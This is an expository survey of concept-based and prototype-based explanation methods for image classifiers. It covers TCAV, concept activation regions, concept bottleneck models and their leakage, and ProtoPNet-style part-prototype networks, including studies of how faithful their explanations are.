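# Concept-based and prototype-based explanations of neural networks

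## Latent representations, concepts and prototypes

A neural network that classifies images turns a photograph into a score for each possible class, such as each species of bird. It computes these scores through millions of multiplications, and the intermediate numbers have no human-readable labels. The field of explainable AI tries to describe such computations in terms people can follow. One common tool is the heatmap, an image overlay that marks the regions that contributed to a prediction. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (Tan, Zhou and Chen, 2024) illustrates a limit of heatmaps with a photograph of a Scott Oriole. The heatmap can show that the score depended on certain areas of the bird, but not which visual features in those areas mattered.

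A concept-based explanation names a property, such as "striped" or "hooked beak", and shows how strongly the network responds to it. A prototype-based explanation shows typical cases, or parts of cases, and how closely the input resembles them, for example by matching a wing in the input to a typical wing. Both use the same numbers inside the network, so neither can reveal more than those numbers encode. Researchers disagree about how far the two kinds differ and about whether prototypes can explain a network that was trained without them. They have only begun to test which kind helps people.

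### From a photograph to class scores

A classifier's input might be a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow from CUB-200-2011, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels. Much of this research uses that dataset, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The classifier might be a ResNet-34, a convolutional network of moderate size. Researchers usually train such a network first on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs of many kinds of objects, and then on the bird photographs.

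Most of the network is the encoder, a stack of layers that computes the latent representation. For this photograph, the latent representation is a grid of 7 by 7 cells with a vector of 512 numbers in each cell, and the space of such vectors is the latent space. Training, rather than a designer, determines what the 512 numbers represent, based on what helps to separate the classes. Each cell corresponds to a region of the photograph, so one vector may describe the sparrow's head and another the twigs behind it. The correspondence is loose because every layer mixes information from neighbouring positions, so a cell can also depend on pixels well outside its region.

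Two short steps lead from the grid to the scores. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, write them as a chain from the input x to the grid h, the pooled vector z and the scores y. Average pooling takes the mean of the 49 cell vectors:

z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h₄₉) / 49

The classification head then holds one vector c for each class, also with 512 entries. The class's logit, its score before a last function turns scores into probabilities, is the dot product z · c: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. (Many heads also add a constant per class, which changes nothing in what follows.)

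Averaging and taking a dot product can change places, so the same logit is also

z · c = (h₁ · c + h₂ · c + … + h₄₉ · c) / 49

The logit is thus the average of the 49 cells' contributions. If the cell over the sparrow's head contributed 98 and the others 0, the logit would be 2. Laid over the photograph, the 49 contributions form a heatmap. It shows where the evidence is but not which features it comes from, because the class vector c combines everything that counts towards a clay-coloured sparrow, including its head and wing bars, into one list of 512 numbers.

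### Concepts, prototypes and examples

A concept is a property people can recognise that has some counterpart in the latent space. The simplest counterpart is a single unit, one of the 512 numbers. In *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) consider this too simple in many cases because networks spread information over many units. They describe vectors with one weight per unit as the current standard. Such a vector is a concept direction if the concept increases along it. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) loosely define a concept as a vector that represents the latent vectors of the inputs to which the concept applies. Their concept score for an input, or part of one, is the dot product of its latent vector and the concept vector.

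A prototype is a latent vector that represents typical cases of a class or pattern, and an input's score is its similarity to that vector. Some prototypes represent whole images, while part-prototypes represent parts, such as a bird's head, and need to match only one patch of the latent representation. In *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), a part-prototype is the size of one grid cell, and the network compares it with all 49 cells of the photograph. People can't interpret a list of several hundred numbers, so a prototype also has to be shown as an image. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of part-prototype models, describes the usual method, which is to show rectangular patches of training images whose latent vectors lie close to the prototype. Another method is to use a decoder, a second network that generates an image from the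 vector.

An example is a real data item, shown because the model treats it as similar to the input or as typical of a class. A prototype is a vector, but it can look identical to an example on screen when it is illustrated with, say, a cropped photograph of a sparrow's head.

Definitions of these terms vary. *Example or Prototype?* (Obermair, Fuchs and colleagues, 2022) defines a concept as explanatory data with all the properties a person needs to reach the model's decisions, and counts examples and prototypes as two ways of showing one. For the handwritten digit "one", an example is a typical "one" from the dataset, and a prototype is an artificial "one" with the main feature, a straight vertical line. The paper distinguishes examples from prototypes by whether the data is real or artificial. It therefore lists the image patches from Chen and colleagues' network under examples, although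 *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (Narayanan and Bergen, 2024) reports that researchers widely cite that network as the standard prototype-based one.

For Boubekki and Clemmensen, concepts are frequent or relevant patterns in the training data, such as "a blue sky", and prototypes are the vectors that represent those patterns in the latent space. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) counts prototypes as one of four types of concept, alongside attributes that people define, clusters of similar samples and phrases from text descriptions. *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues, 2024) also classes prototype networks as concept-based. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods in computer vision, puts concept-based and prototype-based methods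 in separate families. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) points out that ACE, a well-known method for finding concepts automatically, clusters latent vectors into what are really prototypes, although they are called "concepts".

Much of the difference between concepts and prototypes is terminology, but they also differ in whether the explanation comes with a name. If a person chooses the concept "striped" and supplies pictures of stripes, the meaning of the explanation is known from the start, whereas a part-prototype learned by a network is an unlabelled image patch. Elhadri and colleagues list this among the open problems of part-prototype models, because a viewer who is shown two matching patches has to guess whether colour, shape or texture produced the match. Showing more patches per prototype narrows the possibilities, but the viewer still has to guess.

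### Directions and points

A concept direction and a prototype can be the same vector, but concept and prototype methods usually score inputs against it differently. Concept methods tend to project the input onto the vector with a dot product, while prototype methods tend to measure the input's distance from it.

The effect appears even in two dimensions. Let the vector be p = (1, 1), and let two inputs have latent vectors a = (1, 1) and b = (3, 3).

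| Input | Dot product with p | Distance from p |
|---|---|---|
| a = (1, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 |
| b = (3, 3) | 3 + 3 = 6 | √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83 |

Let p = (1, 1), a = (1, 1) and b = (3, 3). The dot product with p ranks b higher, while distance from p ranks a higher. If p is the direction for "striped", b counts as three times as striped as a. If p is the prototype of a striped flank, a matches it exactly and b is an unusual flank, with higher values than the typical case on both dimensions. Changing p to (2, 2) doubles every dot product and leaves that ranking unchanged, but a and b are now equally far from p, so distance no longer ranks a higher. Cosine similarity, which some prototype networks use, compares only angles and so cannot distinguish a from b.

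A line of algebra shows where the two measures part company. For any input x,

−‖x − p‖² = 2 p · x − p · p − x · x

*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) uses this expansion to prove that classifying by squared distance to one prototype per class is equivalent to using a linear classifier. When one input is compared with several prototypes, the term x · x is the same for all of them and cancels, which leaves a dot product plus a constant for each class. When several inputs are compared with one prototype, the term matters. It is 2 for a and 18 for b, which is why b is the worse match by squared distance. A part-prototype's best match is one of the 49 cells of a photograph, and these differ in x · x, so the choice of measure can change which part of the bird the explanation shows.

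Snell and colleagues designed "prototypical networks" for few-shot learning, which means learning to recognise new classes from a handful of labelled examples, not for explaining predictions. Like the explanation methods, these networks use class prototypes, and they compute each one as the mean latent vector of a class's examples.

It is not a strict rule either that concepts are directions and prototypes are points, so a method's scoring formula is a better guide to it than its name. Tan and colleagues score their part-prototypes with dot products because they obtain them from a classification head that also uses dot products. Lee and colleagues list both cluster centres and directions among the usual representations of a concept. Carmichael and colleagues make each prototype a probability distribution over the latent space because, they argue, a single point doesn't show whether a blue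 jay prototype stands for the colour, the shape or the texture of the feathers.

### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

A built-in explanation is part of how a network computes its predictions, because its designers built and trained the network that way. A post-hoc explanation describes how an already trained network arrives at its predictions, without changing them. Both kinds of explanation can use concepts or prototypes.

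The best-known built-in concept method is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) treats it as the founding work of its field. According to *What's in the Bottle*, a survey of these models, an encoder maps the input to concepts that people understand, and a predictor computes the output from those concepts alone. For example, a model that grades knee X-rays might first estimate whether findings such as bone spurs are present, then derive the grade from those estimates. In its original form, the model needs training data in which people have labelled the concepts. The table compares it with one method of each other kind.

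| | Concept | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| **Built-in** | Concept bottleneck model: predicts named concepts, then the class from the concepts | ProtoPNet, by Chen and colleagues: compares image parts with learned part-prototypes |
| **Post-hoc** | TCAV, by Kim and colleagues: tests a trained network's sensitivity to a concept that the user chooses | Post-hoc part-prototype network, by Tan and colleagues: splits a trained classification head into part-prototypes |

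The bottom right cell is the contested one. Poeta and colleagues, whose survey covers papers up to July 2023, exclude it by definition. They require a prototype to be encoded explicitly in the network's weights, so the term fits only models that are explainable by design. Tan and colleagues published their method in 2024, after the survey's cutoff, and Boubekki and Clemmensen find prototypes by clustering the latent vectors of a trained network. Whether such vectors count as prototypes is a matter of definition, but whether they describe the network's computation is a harder, empirical question.

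Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why a particular photograph was labelled Scott Oriole, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour across inputs, such as what generally raises the score for Scott Orioles. Part-prototypes can provide both kinds of explanation, since a class's prototypes stay fixed while the matches change with every photograph. That may be why Carmichael and colleagues describe the explanations of prototype networks as local and Tan and colleagues stress their global side.

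The main issue in choosing between built-in and post-hoc methods is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the network computes. A heatmap centred on a bird's head may convince every viewer and still be wrong if the score came from the foliage. Elhadri and colleagues write that post-hoc methods only approximate a model's predictions and are never perfectly faithful. Carmichael and colleagues hold that built-in methods guarantee faithful explanations because the prototypes take part in the decision.

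Both statements are too strong. Tan and colleagues' part-prototypes add up exactly to the trained class vector, so they explain the logit without approximation, but the exact sum doesn't prove that a given part-prototype represents a wing. As for built-in explanations, Carmichael and colleagues note that researchers typically consider the part-level explanations of part-prototype networks post-hoc, except in a few designs that limit how much of the image each grid cell can draw on. The similarity score does enter the prediction, but it belongs to a grid cell, and linking that cell to a patch of pixels is an interpretation added afterwards.

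## Testing a trained network for a chosen concept

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is a method for checking whether a concept, such as stripes, matters to a trained classifier's prediction of a class, such as "zebra". The classifier has no unit labelled "striped", so the user defines the concept with a set of pictures. TCAV turns these into a concept direction and measures how the zebra logit responds to a small step along it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed the method for users with little or no expertise in machine learning. Users can choose their concepts long after training.

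### TCAV step by step

A test of "striped" for the class "zebra" has five steps.

1. Collect photographs of striped objects, and random photographs for contrast. Neither set has to come from the network's training data.
2. Run both sets through the network and record each photograph's latent representation f(x) at one chosen layer. A grid of cells becomes one long list, so a 7 by 7 grid with 512 numbers per cell turns into a vector of 25,088 numbers.
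3. Train a linear classifier to separate the striped vectors from the random ones. Its boundary is a hyperplane, the many-dimensional version of a straight line. The concept direction v is the vector of length one at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the striped side.
4. For a photograph x of a zebra, compute the directional derivative of the zebra logit h: S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the logit changes with each of the 25,088 numbers, so S(x) is how fast it changes along v.
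5. Repeat step 4 for every photograph of a zebra and report the share with a positive S(x).

If S(x) is positive for 83 of 100 zebra images, the TCAV score is 0.83. The score uses only the sign of S(x), so an image whose zebra logit barely rises counts as much as one whose logit rises steeply.

The score becomes very coarse at the end of a network. In a ResNet-34, only average pooling and the dot product with the class vector c follow the last grid, so the gradient in every cell is c/49 for every photograph. S(x) therefore has the same value for the whole class, and the score can only be 0 or 1. Earlier layers can give scores in between because the gradient there varies from photograph to photograph.

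A linear classifier trained on any two sets of photographs yields a direction, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They accept a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ significantly from 0.5, the value under their null hypothesis. Yeh and colleagues describe a variant that compares the concept's scores with those of random concepts, which are defined by random pictures.

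The test filtered out a misleading result when Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier. At one layer, "dotted" received high scores for zebras, but the test rejected those directions. Among the directions that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important concept. Many of these experiments used a relative version of the method, which replaces the random photographs with pictures of rival textures. The scores therefore compare textures, showing that stripes matter more to the zebra logit than the others do.

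Kim and colleagues also checked TCAV against a known answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption written on it, and varied how often the caption matched the picture. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to measure how much each relied on the picture itself. All four relied mainly on the picture to recognize cabs, while networks trained with less reliable captions relied on it more to recognize cucumbers. TCAV scores followed both patterns.

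Fifty people who saw heatmaps from two of these networks identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Yeh and colleagues write that people were almost always right when they saw TCAV scores instead, but Kim and colleagues, who ran the experiment, don't report showing anyone TCAV scores. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that TCAV helps people, though it is good evidence against those heatmaps.

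A high score shows that a concept is related to a prediction, but it doesn't show that the tested concepts account for that prediction. Yeh and colleagues measure this with a completeness score, which is the share of the network's accuracy above chance that a second model can recover from the concept scores alone. Their example is a model that checks whether an odd number of yes-or-no features is present. A set with one concept per feature has a completeness of 1. Removing any one concept drops the score to 0, because the missing feature determines whether the total is odd.

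TCAV also assumes three things about the latent space. The chosen layer must encode the concept, a hyperplane must separate the vectors of pictures with the concept from those of pictures without it, and the concept's direction must not also represent other concepts. The linear classifier's accuracy on new pictures tests the first two assumptions together. It can't test the third, since a direction that mixes "striped" with "black and white" may still separate the pictures perfectly.

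### From a direction to a region

In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) argue that there is no reason to expect a hyperplane to separate examples with a concept from those without it, because the network was never trained on concept labels. Their example uses tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose the latent vectors for these classes lie at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), respectively. A straight line can separate any one class from the other three, so a linear classification head works well, but no straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones.

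Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They use a kernel κ, a function that is large for two nearby vectors and small for distant ones, and define the concept density at a latent vector h as

ρ(h) = average of κ(h, p) over the positive examples p − average of κ(h, n) over the negative examples n

With the kernel exp(−squared distance), the density is about 0.48 for a new photograph at the tiger point and about −0.48 for one at the lion point, so the sign now separates striped from plain. Comparing each input with every stored example takes time, so Crabbé and van der Schaar draw the region's boundary with a support vector classifier, which needs only some of the examples.

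This makes concepts similar to prototypes. A photograph counts as striped because its latent vector lies near those of stored striped photographs, and if the kernel depends only on distance, the explanation changes only when the distances do. The region still differs from a set of prototypes because a person chose and named the examples, and because there are hundreds of them, none with an individual role in the explanation. If κ is a plain dot product, the density becomes h · (mean of the positives − mean of the negatives), a projection onto a concept direction.

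Crabbé and van der Schaar compared concept regions with concept directions on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and the bird photographs of CUB-200-2011, using 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The regions classified new examples more accurately than the directions, most clearly in deep layers. Linear separation is easier in early layers because their vectors are so long. When each vector has 25,088 numbers, a hyperplane can split 400 examples into almost any two sets, so accuracy on the examples that defined a direction is weak evidence that the direction represents the concept.

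The second comparison is less convincing. It correlates the TCAR and TCAV scores with the true share of a class's images that show the concept. The TCAR score is the share of the class's latent vectors that lie in the concept region.

| Dataset | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This benchmark favors scores that measure whether a concept is present, as TCAR does. TCAR's calculation doesn't use the classification head, so a network could encode white breasts perfectly, give them no weight in any prediction and still have high TCAR scores. TCAV measures sensitivity. Crabbé and van der Schaar count it as an error that TCAV links American crows to yellow wings, but the derivative measures how more yellow would change the crow score, not whether crows are yellow. The regions detect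 concepts better, but testing whether the network uses a concept still requires something like the derivative.

### Where concept directions mislead

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) examined three properties of concept directions that can distort TCAV scores. They used ImageNet photographs and Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes that let them choose which properties define a class.

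A direction belongs to one layer, and directions for the same concept in two layers are consistent only if a step along either has the same effect on the rest of the network. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires the layers in between to compute a linear function, plus at most a periodic function whose period is the concept vector. Real networks are unlikely to do that. In the Elements dataset, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative influence at another, although linear classifiers detected shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. For about 14% of the concept and class pairs tested on ImageNet, and 23% in Elements, at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. The remedy is to compute directions at several layers and distrust results that conflict across layers.

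**Entanglement.** In one version of Elements, triangles were the only red shapes. TCAV gave "red" a high score for the class "striped triangles", which does not depend on colour. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues infer that it probably did not use red, although a network can give red some weight and still make no errors. When red and triangle always occurred together, their directions became nearly identical. Even without such a link, the direction for red also represented "not blue" and "not green". Nicolson and colleagues suggest checking whether the cosine similarities between concept directions fit what is known about the concepts.

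The concept direction has separate weights for every cell of the grid, so if all the example pictures have stripes on the left, the direction represents "stripes on the left" rather than stripes in general. A map of the length of the vector's part in each cell shows this problem, and randomly flipping the example pictures can reduce it. Separate directions for "stripes on the left" and "stripes on the right" can also be useful for finding out whether a network treats the two differently.

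TCAV scores can look convincing even when the concept directions behind them are faulty. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma in skin images and computed directions for clinical concepts such as irregular streaks. Many of the TCAV scores agreed across layers, and irregular features raised the malignant score, as a dermatologist would expect. But with random images for contrast, the linear classifiers reached only 50–65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. With contrast images that lacked the feature, accuracy rose to 60–75%, though opposites such as regular and irregular vascular structures now had unusually similar directions. The researchers concluded that neither set of directions could produce meaningful scores.

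### Concepts that nobody chose

Other methods search the latent space for concepts without examples from a user. ACE, by Ghorbani and colleagues (2019), clusters the latent vectors of image segments. CRAFT, by Fel and colleagues (2023), factorises a matrix of latent vectors. According to Lee and colleagues, clustering and non-negative matrix factorisation are both special cases of this approach. A person still has to inspect and name the results.

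The directions a method finds may also be mixtures of the properties a person would recognise. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) examine when a method is guaranteed to avoid this. They assume that a fixed number of properties, such as wingspan and beak length, generate each image, and that the encoder preserves these properties but may mix them linearly. A method identifies the properties if it is guaranteed to recover each one separately, though possibly in a different order and at a different scale.

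Two classical techniques meet this standard under strict conditions. Principal component analysis requires the properties to be uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie at right angles in the latent space. Independent component analysis allows any angles, but the properties must be statistically independent and at most one may be Gaussian. Real properties often violate these conditions, as the wing and head colours of birds do.

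Leemann and colleagues' remedy relies on the pixels each property affects instead of on statistics. If small changes in two properties affect different pixels, the properties are identifiable even when they are correlated. A weaker version lets the pixels overlap as long as the effects on the image are orthogonal, but it needs an extra condition. Without one, the sky could be divided into "upper sky" and "lower sky" just as well as into "left sky" and "right sky".

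In trained networks, the methods fall short of their theoretical guarantees. On a small classifier of synthetic scenes with uncorrelated properties, independent component analysis scored 0.65 and the disjoint-pixels method scored 0.37, where 1 is perfect recovery. When two properties were correlated, the disjoint-pixels method did better, but it scored only 0.39, against 0.31 for independent component analysis. On CUB-200-2011, the disjoint-pixels method found a direction that runs from black birds to white ones. This concept is plausible, but it can't be checked against the true generating properties of the photographs because no one knows them.

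### Training the concepts in

Concept bottleneck models avoid the search by assigning each concept its own unit before training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to one unit per concept and adding a training penalty for wrong concept predictions. They compare three ways to train the encoder and the head that follows the concept layer:

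- Independent training fits the head to the true concept labels.
- Sequential training fits the encoder first, then the head to the encoder's predictions.
- Joint training fits both at once, with a weight λ that sets how much concept errors count.

The tests used 36,369 knee X-rays with 10 clinical concepts and the CUB-200-2011 photographs with 112 bird attributes. The X-ray column gives the root mean square error on a severity grade from 0 to 3.

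| Training | X-rays: grade error | Birds: species error | Birds: concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3%, with linear classifiers added afterwards |

The bottleneck doesn't worsen predictions on X-rays, but it lowers accuracy on birds by a few percentage points. In the last column, which bears directly on TCAV, linear classifiers on a standard network's latent vectors made about three times as many concept errors as the bottleneck models. If the relevant concepts are known in advance, training a network to predict them works better than assuming a standard network has learned them.

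A bottleneck also lets a user correct a concept and see how the prediction changes. On X-rays, replacing two predicted concepts with their true values cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Correction fails if training puts too little weight on the concepts. A joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01 became slightly worse after correction because its units no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

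### Concept leakage

Accurate concept scores can still carry information that the labels do not name. Suppose two species both have black wings, and the encoder scores "black wings" at 0.91 for one and 0.97 for the other. Both scores round to the correct label, but the head can use the difference between them to tell the species apart. The explanation then cites "black wings", although the prediction depends on other information encoded in the score. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates this with a model whose score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps it predict "male".

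*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage as the information that predicted concepts ĉ add about the class y beyond the true concepts c:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H stands for the remaining uncertainty. If the true concepts leave two species equally likely, H(y | c) is one bit. If the decimals then identify the species, H(y | ĉ, c) is zero and the leakage is one bit.

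Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards a component for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for encoding anything else. In the worst case, a component could encode the entire image. One existing remedy passes only yes-or-no concept values to the head. Almudévar and colleagues instead add a penalty that pulls each component towards a value determined by the concept label alone, such as 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". For a concept with several values, such as wing colour, each value has its own fixed target vector. They liken these targets to the class prototypes in Snell and colleagues' prototypical networks.

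*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage, which is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than its true value does. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052. Two more elaborate designs, concept embedding models and probabilistic bottleneck models, leaked about twice as much, at 0.098 and 0.108. An energy-based model scored only 0.002 because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts, so a low leakage score does not prove that an explanation is faithful. The figures come from a single training run per design.

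*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or its class, so any remaining accuracy comes from another source. A second test replaces the model's predicted concepts with the true ones and checks whether accuracy drops. A label-free bottleneck model, which uses no human concept labels, leaked strongly because its head used class information in the continuous scores. The paper's own design, which models how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage.

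*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept lists are usually incomplete, so a strict bottleneck has to be inaccurate. For instance, a model without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles. On CUB-200-2011, bottleneck models that limit leakage lose more accuracy as the number of concepts falls. The paper proposes allowing some leakage and training the model to still predict well after a user corrects its concepts.

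That is a good argument for using leaky models, but a weaker one for trusting their explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This is hard to accept for a head that receives only yes-or-no concept values, because those values completely determine its output, even when the output is wrong.

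## A network built to compare image parts with prototypes

Unlike a concept bottleneck model, which depends on people to choose and label its concepts, a prototype network needs only class labels because it learns its reference cases during training. It then compares every new input with those cases. Li, Liu and colleagues built such a network for whole images in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017). ProtoPNet, by Chen and colleagues, applied the idea to parts of images and became the starting point for most research on part-prototypes.

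### Whole-image prototypes

Li and colleagues built a network to classify images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. An encoder compresses the 784 pixel values into a latent vector z of 40 numbers, and a decoder turns such vectors back into images. The network also stores 15 prototypes, each a vector of 40 numbers. To classify a digit, it computes the squared distance ‖z − p‖² to each prototype p, then uses a table of learned weights to combine the 15 distances into ten class scores. In the simplest version, with one prototype per class and a weight of −1 on its distance, the network predicts the class of the nearest prototype.

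A prototype lies in the same space as the encoded digits, so the decoder can draw it. The drawing looks like a digit only if the prototype lies close to real ones. Training therefore minimises four quantities together:

- the classification error
- the difference between each image and its decoded version
- the distance from each prototype to the nearest training image, which keeps the prototypes realistic
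- the distance from each training image to the nearest prototype, which makes the prototypes cover the whole dataset

The network classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly, against 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network trained for comparison. But Chen and colleagues report that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototype images when trained on natural photographs. A whole-image prototype also can't show that a bird's head matched but its wing didn't.

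### How ProtoPNet scores a photograph

ProtoPNet has no decoder. Its encoder is a standard network, such as ResNet-34, with two small extra layers. The network stores 10 prototypes for each of the 200 bird species, 2,000 in total, each the size of one grid cell. Four steps lead from the 7 by 7 grid to the logits:

1. **Distance.** For each prototype p, compute the squared distance d² = ‖z − p‖² to each of the 49 cell vectors z.
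2. **Similarity.** Convert each distance into a score, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
3. **Max pooling.** Keep only the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype.
4. **Linear head.** Multiply the 2,000 remaining scores by one weight per prototype and species, and add up the results for each species.

The logarithm strongly favours close matches. With ε = 0.0001, the scores are:

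| Squared distance d² | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

Chen and colleagues illustrate the process with a red-bellied woodpecker. One prototype matches the bird's head with a score of 6.499, and another matches its wing with 4.392. With weights of 1, the two matches add about 10.9 to the woodpecker logit. Each prototype contributes through a single cell, so a wing counts equally wherever it appears in the photograph, whereas an ordinary ResNet-34 averages contributions from all 49 cells.

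To show a match, ProtoPNet enlarges the prototype's 7 by 7 map of scores to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest box around the top 5% of values. The viewer sees this box next to a patch from a training photograph.

### Training the encoder and the prototypes together

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together while the weights of the head stay fixed, at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. Besides the classification error, it minimises two costs:

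Clustering cost = average over images of the smallest ‖z − p‖² between the image's cells and the prototypes of its own species

Separation cost = −(average over images of the smallest ‖z − p‖² between the image's cells and the prototypes of other species)

The clustering cost pulls at least one cell of every sparrow photograph towards a sparrow prototype. The separation cost pushes the photograph's cells away from the prototypes of all other species. The negative weights also push them away, because a cell that resembles a wren prototype lowers the sparrow logit and raises the classification error.

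The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from the training photographs of its species. Each prototype is then the latent vector of a real patch, which can be used to illustrate it. Chen and colleagues prove that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the two highest logits are at least 2m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)) apart. Here m is the number of prototypes per species, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the prototypes may move. Since (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is always greater than 2, with ten prototypes per species the gap must be at least about 14. That is more than the woodpecker's head and wing contribute together, so the theorem covers only confident predictions.

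The third stage retrains only the head, with a penalty that pushes the negative weights towards zero. Each species' final score therefore depends mostly on how much the image resembles that species and less on how little it resembles others.

The first stage of training most affects what the explanation describes, because it changes the encoder. The encoder starts with weights from ImageNet training, and each update adjusts them so that patches cluster around the prototypes of their species. An ordinary ResNet-34 trained on the same photographs has no prototypes to cluster patches around and may arrange its latent space quite differently. A museum that already uses an ordinary classifier would therefore learn little about that classifier by training a ProtoPNet alongside it. The two networks would have different encoders and might recognise a species by different features. In Chen and colleagues'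 tests, the accuracy of the two kinds of network differed by up to 3.5 percentage points.

### Latent similarity and visible similarity

The phrase "this looks like that" describes how image patches look to people, but ProtoPNet computes similarity from latent vectors. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that the explanation works only if patches the network treats as similar also look similar to a person, and vice versa. They tested both directions on CUB-200-2011.

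In the first experiment, they took a correctly classified photograph in which a head prototype matched the bird's head, then searched for faint noise that would move the match elsewhere, for example to the stomach, without changing the predicted species. No pixel changed by more than 8/255 of its range, too little for a person to notice. To measure how often this works, they tried to move each of the five strongest matches in 200 correctly classified photographs. At least one match moved in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 encoder and in 93.0% with a ResNet-34.

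Neural networks in general are vulnerable to such noise. When Hoffmann and colleagues used noise of the same size to attack the predictions instead, accuracy fell to 0%, so ProtoPNet's predictions are at least as easy to manipulate as its explanations. Adversarial training, which adds such noise to the training images, offers partial protection. With the ResNet-34, it cut the attack's success rate to 27.0%, but accuracy on clean photographs fell from 79.6% to 58.8%.

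In the second experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random and heavily compressed their photographs as JPEG files. This left traces that people barely notice but that gave the network a clue to the species. The ResNet-34 version reached 82.1% accuracy on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 46.1% on the originals. Removing the compression also sharply lowered the scores of the best-matching prototypes, and other prototypes took their place.

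The explanations showed ordinary bird parts, with no sign that compression had mattered. This result is more worrying because a real dataset can easily combine images from different sources, such as two hospitals with different scanners. The similarity scores correctly described the network's computation, but the pictures beside them suggested the wrong reason for it. This problem is easier to fix. When the researchers compressed randomly chosen training images across all species, accuracy was 76.6% on the partly compressed test set and 77.7% on the originals. The scores also became steadier, though not completely steady.

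In *Birds look like cars* (2025), Baniecki and Biecek manipulate the reasoning itself. Their example, a ProtoViT, is a part-prototype network built on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. It identifies bird species with 85% accuracy by comparing the birds with prototypes of cars. They conclude that prototype networks are inherently uninterpretable and that people can overlook this because they tend to see the resemblance they expect. The example doesn't fully support that conclusion, because ProtoPNet's projection step uses only patches from a species' own photographs, so normal training would not produce car prototypes for birds. But it shows that a network can classify well through comparisons that make no sense to a person.

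### Several patches for one prototype

*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProtoConcepts to make it easier to tell which property two matching patches share. The method turns each prototype from a point into a ball with a centre and a radius. Every latent vector inside the ball receives the same score, so all the training patches inside it illustrate the prototype equally well. The network can show several of them, and projection becomes unnecessary.

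The extra patches can correct a first impression of what a prototype represents. For the male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet shows one patch with a red throat, which suggests that the colour matters. The patches in the corresponding ProtoConcepts ball have red or grey throats, so Ma and colleagues infer that the prototype represents a broader concept, the grey head and its transition to the body.

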